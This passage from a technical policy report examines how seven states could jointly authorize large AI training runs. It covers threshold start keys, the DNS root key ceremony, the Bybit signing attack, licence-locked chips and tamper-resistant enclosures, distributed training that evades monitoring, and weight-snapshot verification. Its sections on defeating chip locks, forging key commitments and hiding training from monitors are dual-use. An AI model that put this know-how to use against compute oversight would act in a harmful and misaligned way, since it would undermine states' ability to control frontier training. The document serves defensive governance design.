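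Bloc A does not know the secret number behind that value, so it cannot draw a real curve through that number. But five points are needed to determine the curve, and the four honest states together hold only four, so Bloc A can invent commitments that pass all four states' checks. It would then have the whole key, while everyone else would wrongly believe that signing required five of the seven states.

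The states can prevent this with little extra work. Each one can prove that it knows the numbers behind its published values, or they can all publish hashes of those values before anyone reveals them. The flaw is easy to overlook. Benaloh and colleagues found it in a published voting protocol that came with a proof of security.

At the end, the states should compare hashes of the whole exchange to make sure they all saw the same messages. They could do this in person, with each delegation bringing its own computers to a neutral building. They also need to check sample chips from the factory, because the key they created is useless if the manufacturer builds a different public key into the chips.

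### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The internet has had a public routine for using an important key since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the system's answers, and the chain of signatures starts with a single key for the root, the top level of the system. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls this root key. The company Verisign holds a second key, which it uses to sign the root's everyday data and replaces every three months. ICANN uses the root key to sign Verisign's keys, as CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.

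Hardware security modules (HSMs) hold the DNS root key. These tamper-resistant devices create and use keys without releasing them in readable form. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN function that manages the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM with their smart cards. The officers come from outside ICANN and Verisign. Every card has the PIN 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection depends on who can get the cards.

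The officers' cards are kept in safe deposit boxes inside a safe in the ceremony building. Each officer has a key to a box that holds a card in a tamper-evident bag. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), opening a box also takes a guard key, which the ceremony administrator holds. Two people know the combination of the safe that holds the boxes, and two others know the combination of the safe containing the HSMs.

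The administrator follows a written script, and an internal witness records every departure from it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least thirteen people who must attend, including an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. IANA tries to have a fourth officer present in case one of the three can't do the job. It also broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the recordings.

Verisign sends the file to be signed a month or two in advance. At the ceremony, a laptop started from a read-only disc displays the file's hash as a list of 32 words, such as "ringbolt" and "sardonic". Verisign's representative reads the words from the company's own copy, and everyone compares them with the screen. The administrator tells the program to sign only after this check. IANA (2026) reported that the root key had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

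Changing the root key takes far longer than using it, because servers all over the internet store a copy of the public key. ICANN published the latest key in January 2025 and switched to it on 11 October 2026, the second such change ever. Before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the servers that send it data had recognized the new key.

The switch went well. The Japanese registry's notice, JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), reports that ICANN declared it complete on 15 October, as planned, while looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated faults. For example, one administrator's older servers could not look up signed names, which delayed email. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Even though most server owners were willing, 21 months passed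 between publishing the new key and using it. States would probably have more trouble replacing a start key on chips whose owners may object.

### What states could copy from it

Much of the routine would suit a start key, including the script, the witnesses, the spare officers and the practice of comparing hashes aloud. IANA's transport rule would suit it too. If couriers lose track of a device carrying a new key, even briefly, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

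But the officers, though valuable as witnesses, do not share the power to sign and cannot veto its use. The cards unlock a device that contains the whole key, and one organization owns the device, the building and the safes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes on film if the officers can't attend or send their keys in time. If neither of the usual facilities is available, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere.

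This is sensible for the DNS, because names would stop working for many people if the root's signatures expired. But an unsigned training run is only delayed, so the key-holding states can adopt a rule that nobody may override, and rivals would be unlikely to accept anything else. No state should keep another's key, and the states should not store their keys in a shared building, where one government could seize a quorum.

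An international secretariat might still be tempted to keep copies of the keys. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which ordinary citizens acted as trustees under a threshold scheme. The election administrator kept the trustees' devices in safes under its control, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. Benaloh and colleagues note that organizers get most of the blame when a volunteer loses a key, so they have a strong incentive to obtain copies. A secretariat facing an angry developer and a missing signature would be under the same pressure.

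Each state should therefore keep its key and any backup on its own territory, in HSMs it chose. IANA requires devices validated under an American standard, but that validation would not reassure bloc B if bloc A included the United States. Using HSMs is also a reason to prefer separate signatures to a threshold scheme, because ordinary signing is a standard function, whereas the protocols for a joint key may require custom software inside the device.

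### Signing the example request

Suppose the developer of the 3.1×10^26 FLOP run sends its request file directly to all seven states. Each state computes the file's hash, or fingerprint, with its own software and reads it out to the others over a line they trust. If any hash differs, the states don't all have the same file, and the process stops.

Each government then reviews the request. Engineers check that the compute budget fits the cluster, security agencies consider who the developer is, and ministers decide. If a government approves, it sends the fingerprint to its signing officers by a different route from the request. They open the safe, take out the HSM, compute the fingerprint again from their own copy, and sign only if the two match.

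If the states use separate signatures, each can sign on a day of its choice, whereas FROST requires five states to exchange two rounds of messages. The calculations take well under a second, but if the signing computers are kept offline for safety, someone has to carry each message in and out by hand.

The states then publish the signed authorization. The last step in the table, a second signature after a week, guards against deception. All the times are rough estimates, since no state has held such a session.

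| Step | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and comparing fingerprints | 1 | Calls across time zones |
| National review | 30 | Engineers, security agencies and ministers |
| Signing | 1 | Opening safes and following the script |
| Public waiting period | 7 | Letting others inspect what the states signed |
| Confirmation and delivery to the chips | 1 | A second trip to the safe |

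The total is 40 days, of which the cryptography takes a few seconds. Delivery is also quick, because the request and five pairs of signatures come to about 20 kilobytes, or 2 gigabytes when sent to all 100,000 chips.

The process would add 44% to a 90-day run if the cluster stood idle throughout, so a developer would file while the chips were still busy with other work or before they were installed. ICANN similarly must sign the root's keys at least 33 days before the quarter in which Verisign uses them. But Verisign's request follows the same pattern every quarter, while a training plan may change until the last week, so filing 40 days early would force the developer to settle its plan sooner than its engineers would like.

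### The Bybit theft

A signing officer can follow every step and still approve the wrong thing if the screen shows one message and the device signs another. This happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, in a theft that the FBI put at about $1.5 billion and attributed to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed. Its staff used Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another company, to prepare what they thought was a routine transfer. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, wrote that day that all the signers had seen the correct destination and a genuine Safe web address. But the message they signed changed the program controlling the wallet, which let the thieves empty it.

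Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia to investigate. In its interim report, Sygnia found that someone had altered the application's code on Safe's servers two days before the fraudulent transaction. The altered code acted only on particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers noticed nothing. Two minutes after the transaction went through, the attackers put clean code back. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, and Safe confirmed that the attackers had got in through a Safe developer's computer.

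The signers kept their keys in separate hardware devices, and the thieves did not steal a key or break a signature scheme. The devices did not show in readable form what the transaction would do, so the signers relied on the web page. Requiring more signatures would probably not have helped, because the additional signers would have looked at the same page.

Key-holding states would face the same danger if they reviewed requests through a shared website. An attacker could show them the familiar request for 100,000 chips while sending their devices an authorization for a secret cluster to sign. Tricking them into signing a new list of keys would be even worse, because it would give the attacker lasting control, much like the control the thieves gained over Bybit's wallet.

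### Making sure officials sign what they see

The signing device should have its own display and generate what it shows from the exact bytes it is about to sign. An official can't judge a request from its hash, so the device should also show the main terms in plain words, such as the developer, the host state, the number of chips, the compute budget and the expiry date. This is practical because a request is a short form with fixed fields. A wallet transaction can run almost any program, which makes its effect much harder to display.

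Each state should also write its own software to read requests. Swiss Post's voting system is a partial precedent. It holds four of its keys on four machines with different operating systems, so that a flaw in one operating system does not expose all four keys. Benaloh and colleagues could not tell whether the voting software on those machines also differs. Separate programs may sometimes disagree about a harmless detail, such as how to read a date. The states would then lose a day finding out why, but that is better than signing a request without knowing what it says.

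IANA's policy allows the root key to sign only the root's set of keys. A state could similarly use one key for training runs and another for changes to the list of keys. Then, even if an attacker fooled five states into signing a false authorization, the chips would not accept it as a new list.

The waiting period gives the states a second chance to notice a deception. If each state has an independent 20% chance of missing a switched message, the chance that at least five of the seven miss it, giving the false authorization enough signatures, is about 1 in 200. If the chips also require a second signature a week after publication, any state that spots the switch can warn the others, and the attack works only if all seven miss it. The chance of that is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. But if the states all rely on the same corrupted display, they may all miss the switch both times.

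Requiring a confirmation is safer than allowing a signed objection during the week, because the chips' owner could keep an objection from reaching the chips, whereas blocking a confirmation would leave them locked. The officials should confirm only authorizations that the states have published, so that a false one an attacker kept secret would never take effect. A state that wants to block a run could raise a false alarm, but the others can compare the published file with the request to see whether anything has changed.

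## Making chips refuse to work without a valid licence

A signed authorization restrains a developer only if the chips will not train without it. The states may also want to withdraw permission during a 90-day run. Since a chip's owner can block any command to stop, the published designs give each chip a licence for a limited amount of work, after which the chip needs a new licence to continue.

### What happens inside the chip

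A licence for one chip has to identify that chip, or a developer with 100,000 chips could copy it to all the others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence format that contains the chip's identity number, the amount of work allowed, a serial number and a signature. The chip keeps its identity number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite.

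The serial number prevents the developer from using one licence twice. The chip stores the last number it accepted and rejects that number and any older ones, which requires memory that survives a power cut. Petrie's main design doesn't need this memory. Instead, a circuit on the chip generates a random 128-bit number, called a challenge, and a licence works only if its signature covers that number. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new challenge repeats an old one is about 10^-25.

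Next, the chip uses its stored public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to its allowance, a counter that falls as the chip works. The counter could track arithmetic operations, energy or data transfers. In an earlier design from 2024, Petrie preferred clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with. At an assumed 1.8 billion cycles per second, a week's allowance is about 1.1×10^15 cycles.

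A licence could instead expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a clock that the owner cannot stop or set back. Counting cycles is simpler, though it lets an owner save up allowance by leaving chips unused. In *Part II*, the flexHEG report on technical options, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest limiting this by requiring usage reports. The circuits in Petrie's 2025 design reset their allowance to zero when they lose power, so nobody can switch off licensed chips and store them for later. But every restart then requires a new licence, so a power cut would leave the whole cluster waiting for licences at once.

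When the allowance reaches zero, the chip can stop completely or slow down. Ansari describes a 2024 proposal from RAND, an American research organization, that would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal. The example cluster would then take almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Slowing down leaves the chips usable for small jobs and is less disruptive for an owner whose licence is late. A complete stop is safer if the owner has many more chips than the states know about.

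### Licensing in firmware

The RAND proposal, by Gabriel Kulp and others, and Petrie's 2024 design would both add licensing to the security features that AI chips already have. Nvidia's H100, for example, has secure boot, the start-up check mentioned earlier, and counters that track its operations and data transfers. New firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip's basic functions) could compare those counters with a licence and slow the chip when the allowance ran out.

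Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a chip. But most of Intel's customers have little reason to attack the lock, while a government that wanted a forbidden AI model might spend billions on breaking it. Ansari considers the counters already on chips the weakest basis for a lock against a determined opponent, because they were built for finding faults and firmware can access them.

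A chip could easily check a 5-of-7 rule, since its firmware can store seven public keys and count valid signatures. This would cost little because the chip needs no new parts. The states could replace a stolen key through a firmware update, but normally only the manufacturer can sign one, so the manufacturer would in effect control the list of keys.

Petrie now presents this design as the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it. The design could suit a government that licenses cooperative domestic companies, but for the seven states it would be a temporary measure at best.

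### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexHEG design moves the check to a separate guarantee processor, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. The processor's makers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets, and each bloc could compare randomly chosen processors with the published plans. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. In the example, one could come from each bloc and the third from the neutral state.

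In the stronger version, data entering or leaving the AI chip goes through the processor, which blocks it if the licence lapses. This would stop a large run, because its chips constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for other companies to add such a processor is the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. A card is easier to retrofit than a part of the chip, but also easier for an attacker to disconnect.

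This design is the best fit for an m-of-n rule because the processor can apply any of the voting rules described earlier and accept a new list of keys from a quorum. It can also read the authorization and check each licence against the approved budget and dates.

The enclosure has to protect both the processor and its connection to the AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example when an intruder breaks a fine conductive mesh in its walls. It might erase the secret keys or destroy the chip with a voltage surge. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

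Building a tamper-resistant box around an AI chip is difficult because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The box must let air or coolant through without leaving an opening for tools. One enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but technicians would have to open it more often for repairs, or the owner would have to install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

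False alarms would also destroy some chips. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, the example cluster would lose about 25 chips during the run. Training could continue, though the owner would want compensation.

Petrie and Aarne do not give a price, but they roughly guess that developers would tolerate an increase in data-centre costs of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. At $30,000 per chip, the example's chips cost $3 billion, so a 5% increase on the chips alone would be $150 million. They also estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring H100s would use computing power equivalent to about 3% of each chip's capacity.

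### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads licence checks across thousands of security blocks, so an attacker has no central processor to target. Each block has its own challenge generator, signature checker and allowance, and does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. A block with no allowance stops doing its job, and the resulting errors spoil the computation.

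The signature checker takes up most of a block. At four transistors per gate, a 9,000-gate checker needs 36,000, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget for each block looks tight, because protection against attacks that measure power use or disturb the voltage takes extra circuitry. Even if blocks were three times as large, they would use only 1.5% of the transistors. The harder part is designing them well and fitting them in without slowing the chip.

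To disable the blocks individually, an attacker would have to make thousands of tiny edits without breaking anything. If each edit worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 10,000 would work is about 1 in 22,000. But the attacker wouldn't need that many edits if all the blocks shared a design flaw, or if the attacker had the licence key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use a different type of cryptography and some that use none.

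The blocks store their permanent public keys in mask read-only memory, which is built into the circuit pattern itself. A block could check five signatures one after another with the same circuit, but it would need more time and space for seven keys. This is another reason to prefer a single threshold signature for these chips.

Every block also has to send out its challenge, roughly 10 kilobytes per chip. Petrie notes that this may worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet, since outgoing data could hide stolen secrets.

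| Design | Fit with a 5-of-7 rule | Main cost | Can the states replace a public key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Easy to program | The manufacturer's cooperation | Yes, but the manufacturer normally has to sign the change |
| Guarantee processor | Best, including separate rules for each bloc | A new processor, a sealed enclosure and harder repairs | Yes, if a quorum signs the change |
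| Embedded blocks | One threshold signature fits best | About 0.5% of the transistors and a new chip design | No |

The guarantee processor looks like the best main lock for the seven states because they can replace its keys and it can check an authorization's terms. Embedded blocks could back it up in later chips. A thief would then need to defeat both, but honest developers would also depend on two systems that could fail.

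### How often to renew the licence

A shorter licence lets the states stop a run sooner but gives the developer more chances to be left waiting. The example cluster performs 4×10^19 FLOP per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so if the states withdraw permission just after renewing a weekly licence, the cluster can still do

4×10^19 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

| Licence length | Licences for 90 days | Most compute left after withdrawal | Share of the run |
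|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 180 | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 90 | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 1.1% |
| 1 week | 13 | 2.4×10^25 FLOP | 7.8% |
| 30 days | 3 | 1.0×10^26 FLOP | 33% |

These limits hold only if a new licence tops the allowance up to one week. If it adds a week to whatever remains, a developer can build up a reserve by renewing early.

Thirty days seems too long for a licence, because a single one would permit a run as large as the threshold. Licences of a day or less give much tighter control, but even a fairly short break in communication could stop the cluster. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken link or carry the files in by hand. A weekly licence seems a reasonable compromise for a run of this length.

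If the states withdraw permission after nine weeks, when the cluster has done 70% of the training, the developer still has the weights produced so far. Renewals are therefore most useful early in the run, or when tests during training reveal a danger that would grow with more compute.

### Who signs the renewals

If the quorum signs every renewal, the states keep full control, but they must hold 13 signing sessions on time. If each willing state meets a deadline with probability 0.9, as assumed earlier, all 13 sessions would succeed with probability 0.974^13, or about 0.71, so nearly three runs in ten would have at least one late renewal. If practice raised each state's probability to 0.99, fewer than one run in 2,000 would have one.

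Repeated approval also gives a blocking group more power. Three states could approve the run, wait until the developer had spent two months on it, and then demand concessions for the next signature. The treaty could limit this by allowing a state to refuse a renewal only for stated reasons, such as a failed safety test, though the chips could not verify that a reason was genuine.

The quorum could instead sign the authorization once and delegate renewals to an automated service with its own key. The service could issue renewals within seconds, which matters after a power cut, but it would be a single target. An attacker could steal its key to keep the run going after the states had withdrawn permission, or shut the service down to stop the run.

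The damage a thief could do with a stolen key depends on the chip. A guarantee processor could require every renewal to fall within the budget, dates and chip list that the quorum signed, so the key could not be used to start a different run. Petrie's basic blocks check only that a licence is genuine and matches their challenge, so a stolen key could unlock them for any work.

It would be better for each of the seven states to run its own automated renewal service, with a key separate from the one it uses for authorizations. The chips would require renewals from any five of them. Each service would keep signing until its government told it to stop, so any three governments could end the run by stopping their services. These keys would be easier to steal than keys in a safe because the computers holding them have to stay available. But even if a thief had a 10% chance of stealing each key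 in a year, the chance of getting five would be about 0.018%, compared with 10% for a single service with a similar key. The services should use different software, for the reasons given earlier.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder option. A few known chips belonging to the host state approve its licences, and the other states monitor all communication with those chips. The other states can see each licence but cannot refuse it. This could handle licences for ordinary work below the threshold, where a foreign veto would be hard to accept, but it would not enforce a shared start key.

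### When the host state attacks the lock

The host state has the chips in its own buildings and can take some of them apart. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, would withstand such access. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections, and chip firms rarely ask outside experts to attack their products before sale. Designers also face pressure to favour speed over security. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

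Some of the evidence comes from confidential computing, which is meant to protect data and programs even from a computer's owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Such systems generally don't claim to resist sophisticated physical attacks, because their makers designed them for cloud customers who share a trusted building, not for a host state attacking its own chips.

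Sealed enclosures are stronger, but Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best ones now available. When they wrote, only four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic devices, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost per device of doing so. A state could unlock a cluster of 100,000 chips if each one took a technician ten minutes, but not if each one took a laboratory a month.

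Ansari argues that locks should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. Suppose the host state secretly unlocks 10,000 of the example's chips, which would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors examine 50 of the 100,000 at random, the chance that they choose no altered chip is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005.

Inspectors would have a 99.5% chance of examining at least one altered chip. If the host state altered only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one, but the 1,000 altered chips would take almost eight years to reach the threshold.

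This works only if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can recognize. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, so they suggest several layers of protection, including cameras that record continuously. Inspectors must also choose for themselves which chips to examine, and they need rules for repairs, which give technicians an innocent reason to open an enclosure.

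Inspection does little against a host state that no longer cares about being caught, because the state can expel the inspectors and start removing the locks. An enclosure that destroys the chip when tampered with would make removal slow and expensive, giving the other states time to respond with sanctions or by resuming their own training. A tamper-evident seal would warn them without slowing the removal.

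Ansari considers tampering at the factory a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change to a design can affect a whole production run. To guard against this, the states could take apart a random sample of new chips and compare them with the approved design. This would require the manufacturer to disclose much more about its chips than it normally does.

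### The manufacturer's firmware key

A licence check that runs in firmware can be bypassed without opening the chip. Secure boot accepts any firmware with the manufacturer's signature. If the manufacturer signs a version that leaves out the check, the chip will run it and work without any of the states' seven keys. The manufacturer might sign such a version by mistake or because its government ordered it to, and a thief who had the signing key could also sign one.

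In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the network of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and later published some of what it stole, including two certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. The theft shows that a major chip company can have signing keys stolen, and that an expiry date gives little protection if the device doesn't enforce it. It doesn't show that anyone could unlock an AI chip, because the stolen certificates were not the keys that protect the firmware on Nvidia's chips.

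Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. The limiter was a real but much weaker example of a chip restricting a particular kind of work. In March 2021, Nvidia had accidentally disabled it on one model by releasing a test version of its driver.

Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to another party by revoking the old key. The chip should accept new firmware only if both the manufacturer and a quorum of the seven states have signed it. The manufacturer could then vouch that the update works, and the states could check that it keeps the lock. Urgent security fixes would take longer, so the states might need a faster review for them.

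The chip should also refuse to install earlier firmware, or an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw. The circuit that checks these signatures must be unchangeable, because otherwise an update could replace it. A guarantee processor needs the same protection for its own firmware. But the processor could still withhold data from an AI chip whose manufacturer had removed the licence check, provided the chip connected to the cluster only through the processor.

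### How soon locked chips could be ready

Ansari's April 2026 review lists hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, with no working prototypes. It repeats an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that widespread use would take another four years. If work started in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The estimate dates from 2024, so it does not reflect any progress since then.

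Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by a different method. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier training. Until then, a developer could use older chips, which have no locks. Retrofitted parts or firmware might be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate, and basic tamper-evident enclosures in one to three. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, before companies finished the largest planned data centres, but that date no longer looks achievable.

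The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, mainly to prevent smuggling. It does not call for foreign governments to approve training runs. Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a target. It has since developed optional software that can help owners show where their chips are.

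Other commercial features are moving closer to what a lock would need. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that confidential computing on its Vera Rubin generation would protect a whole rack, so Ansari's report that it did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips seems out of date. Rack-wide protection could help chips prove which software they are running. But Nvidia would still control the firmware, and while it has a commercial reason to protect its customers' data, it has little reason to lock them out.

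## Tying the authorization to one declared run

A licence that only switches chips on leaves their owner free to compute anything. The seven states could approve the example run based on its declared data and code, and the developer could then spend the 90 days training a different model, with a genuine licence and within the compute budget. To prevent this without requiring the states' approval for small jobs, a lock has to detect when a chip is part of a large run and then check that the run is the one they approved.

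### Recognizing a large run

The states could give every chip an allowance of computing that needs no authorization, such as 10% of its time. This would suit researchers who train small models in short bursts, but a company serving customers around the clock would need a licence. The allowance would not stop a patient developer, because each chip counts only its own work. The example's 100,000 chips could stay within their allowances and still reach 10^26 FLOP together in about 289 days.

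Another method limits the links between chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes "fixed set", a companion to RAND's firmware licences that lets chips exchange data at high speed only within a pre-authorized group. A university could fine-tune models, or a company could run them, at full speed in a group of 16 chips. The connections between groups would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training, in which chips have to exchange results at every step.

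Compute accounting tracks the computation used to train each model rather than the connections between chips. FlexHEG's guarantee processors can sign messages to each other, which lets them add up the work of many chips. Petrie and colleagues expect the processors to be able to prove that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The processors could also encrypt the weights before these leave a chip's enclosure, so that only another guarantee processor could read them and continue the count. This approach would interfere least with ordinary work, because weather forecasting and running finished models would not count, and each small model would have its own total.

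But the processor would have to identify training and find the weights in the chip's memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, found no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since built a classifier that detects training from nine readings on Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It was right about 98% of the time overall, but much less often when the training was best disguised. It depends on the owner being unable to falsify the readings, and it cannot identify which model a chip is training.

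### Training over ordinary internet connections

Limits on links are becoming less effective because developers can now train with much less communication. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each small cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. The clusters average these changes and continue. Kryś and colleagues (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that when INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes. They add that a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern.

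Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer with many clusters, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, connected at 100 megabits per second for up to two years:

| Target | Clusters | Hardware cost | Compute one data centre would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

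The two clusters in the first row overshoot their target. Large distributed runs are inefficient because the copies of the model diverge and because a small cluster can hold only a small model, which then trains on far more data than it can use well. An evader who spent $3.8 billion to reach 10^26 FLOP would get a model that a normal data centre could train with about a fifth of the compute. Under the example's threshold, that smaller run would not need approval. This kind of evasion therefore threatens a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP much more than a start key at 10^26.

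That conclusion could change as the methods improve. The largest real run that Rahman cites used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 as much as the largest simulated run. The simulation's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

Rahman argues that "fixed set" would block the communication DiLoCo needs, but this would require a very low speed limit between groups. In the simulation, cutting the connection to 30 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run to $119 million, and only at 10 megabits does it reach $2.8 billion. Chatbots can need more than that. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, each with about 200 bytes of packaging. Sixteen such chips would send

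16 × 2,000 × 200 × 8 ≈ 51 million bits per second.

That is a worst case, but it suggests a limit tight enough to stop the training could also stop an honest service. Ansari cites a warning that the usefulness of network restrictions is "increasingly questionable".

A limit on memory is more promising. Fifty older A100 chips compute no faster than 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so they can hold a larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to 16 H100s, for clusters that MIRI's draft treaty exempts from monitoring. MIRI estimated that the cap would nearly double an evader's costs, while Rahman's paper, a month later, estimated an increase of about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run. In both estimates, the evader would need about five times as many clusters, and so would have to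 hide more purchases and rely on more technicians who might talk.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that competent evaders might get around this. Rahman expects such monitoring to achieve very little. For the seven states, a chip register combined with compute accounting looks like a better foundation than any limit on network speed.

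### Checking code and data at the start

Once the chips detect a large run, they must compare it with the request. In a measured start-up, a chip hashes each piece of software before running it, then signs the list of hashes as an attestation. A guarantee processor can compare that list with the authorization and leave the chip disconnected if the two differ.

For a large run, the attestation has to cover the whole cluster. Nvidia's rack-wide protection is a first step, but at 72 chips per rack, the example cluster would fill about 1,400 racks. The states would still need a way to combine the reports from all the racks, confirm that they describe parts of the same job, and check the data passing between racks.

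The same attested training program might produce a chemistry model or a chatbot depending on its data, so the chips have to check the data as well. The developer could divide the data into batches, hash each one, and include in the request a single hash of the whole ordered list. The guarantee processors could then check each batch as it arrived.

Shavit proposes that chips log such a commitment when training starts. This would make it hard for a developer to invent a false history later, because it would have to commit to the false data before knowing what weights the real run would produce. Shavit notes that this doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. The states could fix the tasks and the scoring program in advance, but not the model's attempts.

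Deliberately obscure code is harder to verify. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes verifying what code a chip is running, and where the model and data are, when the developer is trying to hide them.

### Weight snapshots and repeated calculations

Shavit's main proposal is to check the run through the weights it produces. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes a chip, copies the part of the model in its memory, and logs a hash of the copy. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later take hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show where each hash fits in the transcript.

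The inspectors then choose a few stretches between checkpoints and repeat the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, they accept that stretch. The developer's data never has to leave the trusted cluster.

Suppose the developer diverts the whole example cluster to a secret model for two days. The secret model would get about 7×10^24 FLOP, or twice what Rahman reports for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. In Shavit's illustrative figures, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. If inspectors examine 20 chips, they can expect 0.1 × 2 × 20 = 4 snapshots from those two days, and the chance of finding none is e^-4, or about 2%.

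It is harder to prove that a transcript is false. Rounding makes repeated training runs differ slightly, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, which leaves room for cheating. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the technique with fabricated transcripts. A state could also spend more on a fake than the original run cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future research.

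Exact matches would remove much of that room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied why the same model can give slightly different numbers from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. That order normally depends on things an operator can record, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests in a batch. When these were held fixed, repeated runs of standard software gave identical results, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

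Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the chips' rounding. In tests on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, it exactly reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip for one kind of layer. For the more complicated attention layer, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. Inspectors could therefore check a rival's calculations without owning the same chips.

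These experiments covered only finished models. Training also involves backpropagation and summing updates across chips, and some software for both adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Fixed-order versions exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them. Repeating a training run exactly therefore seems achievable, but Cankaya did not test it.

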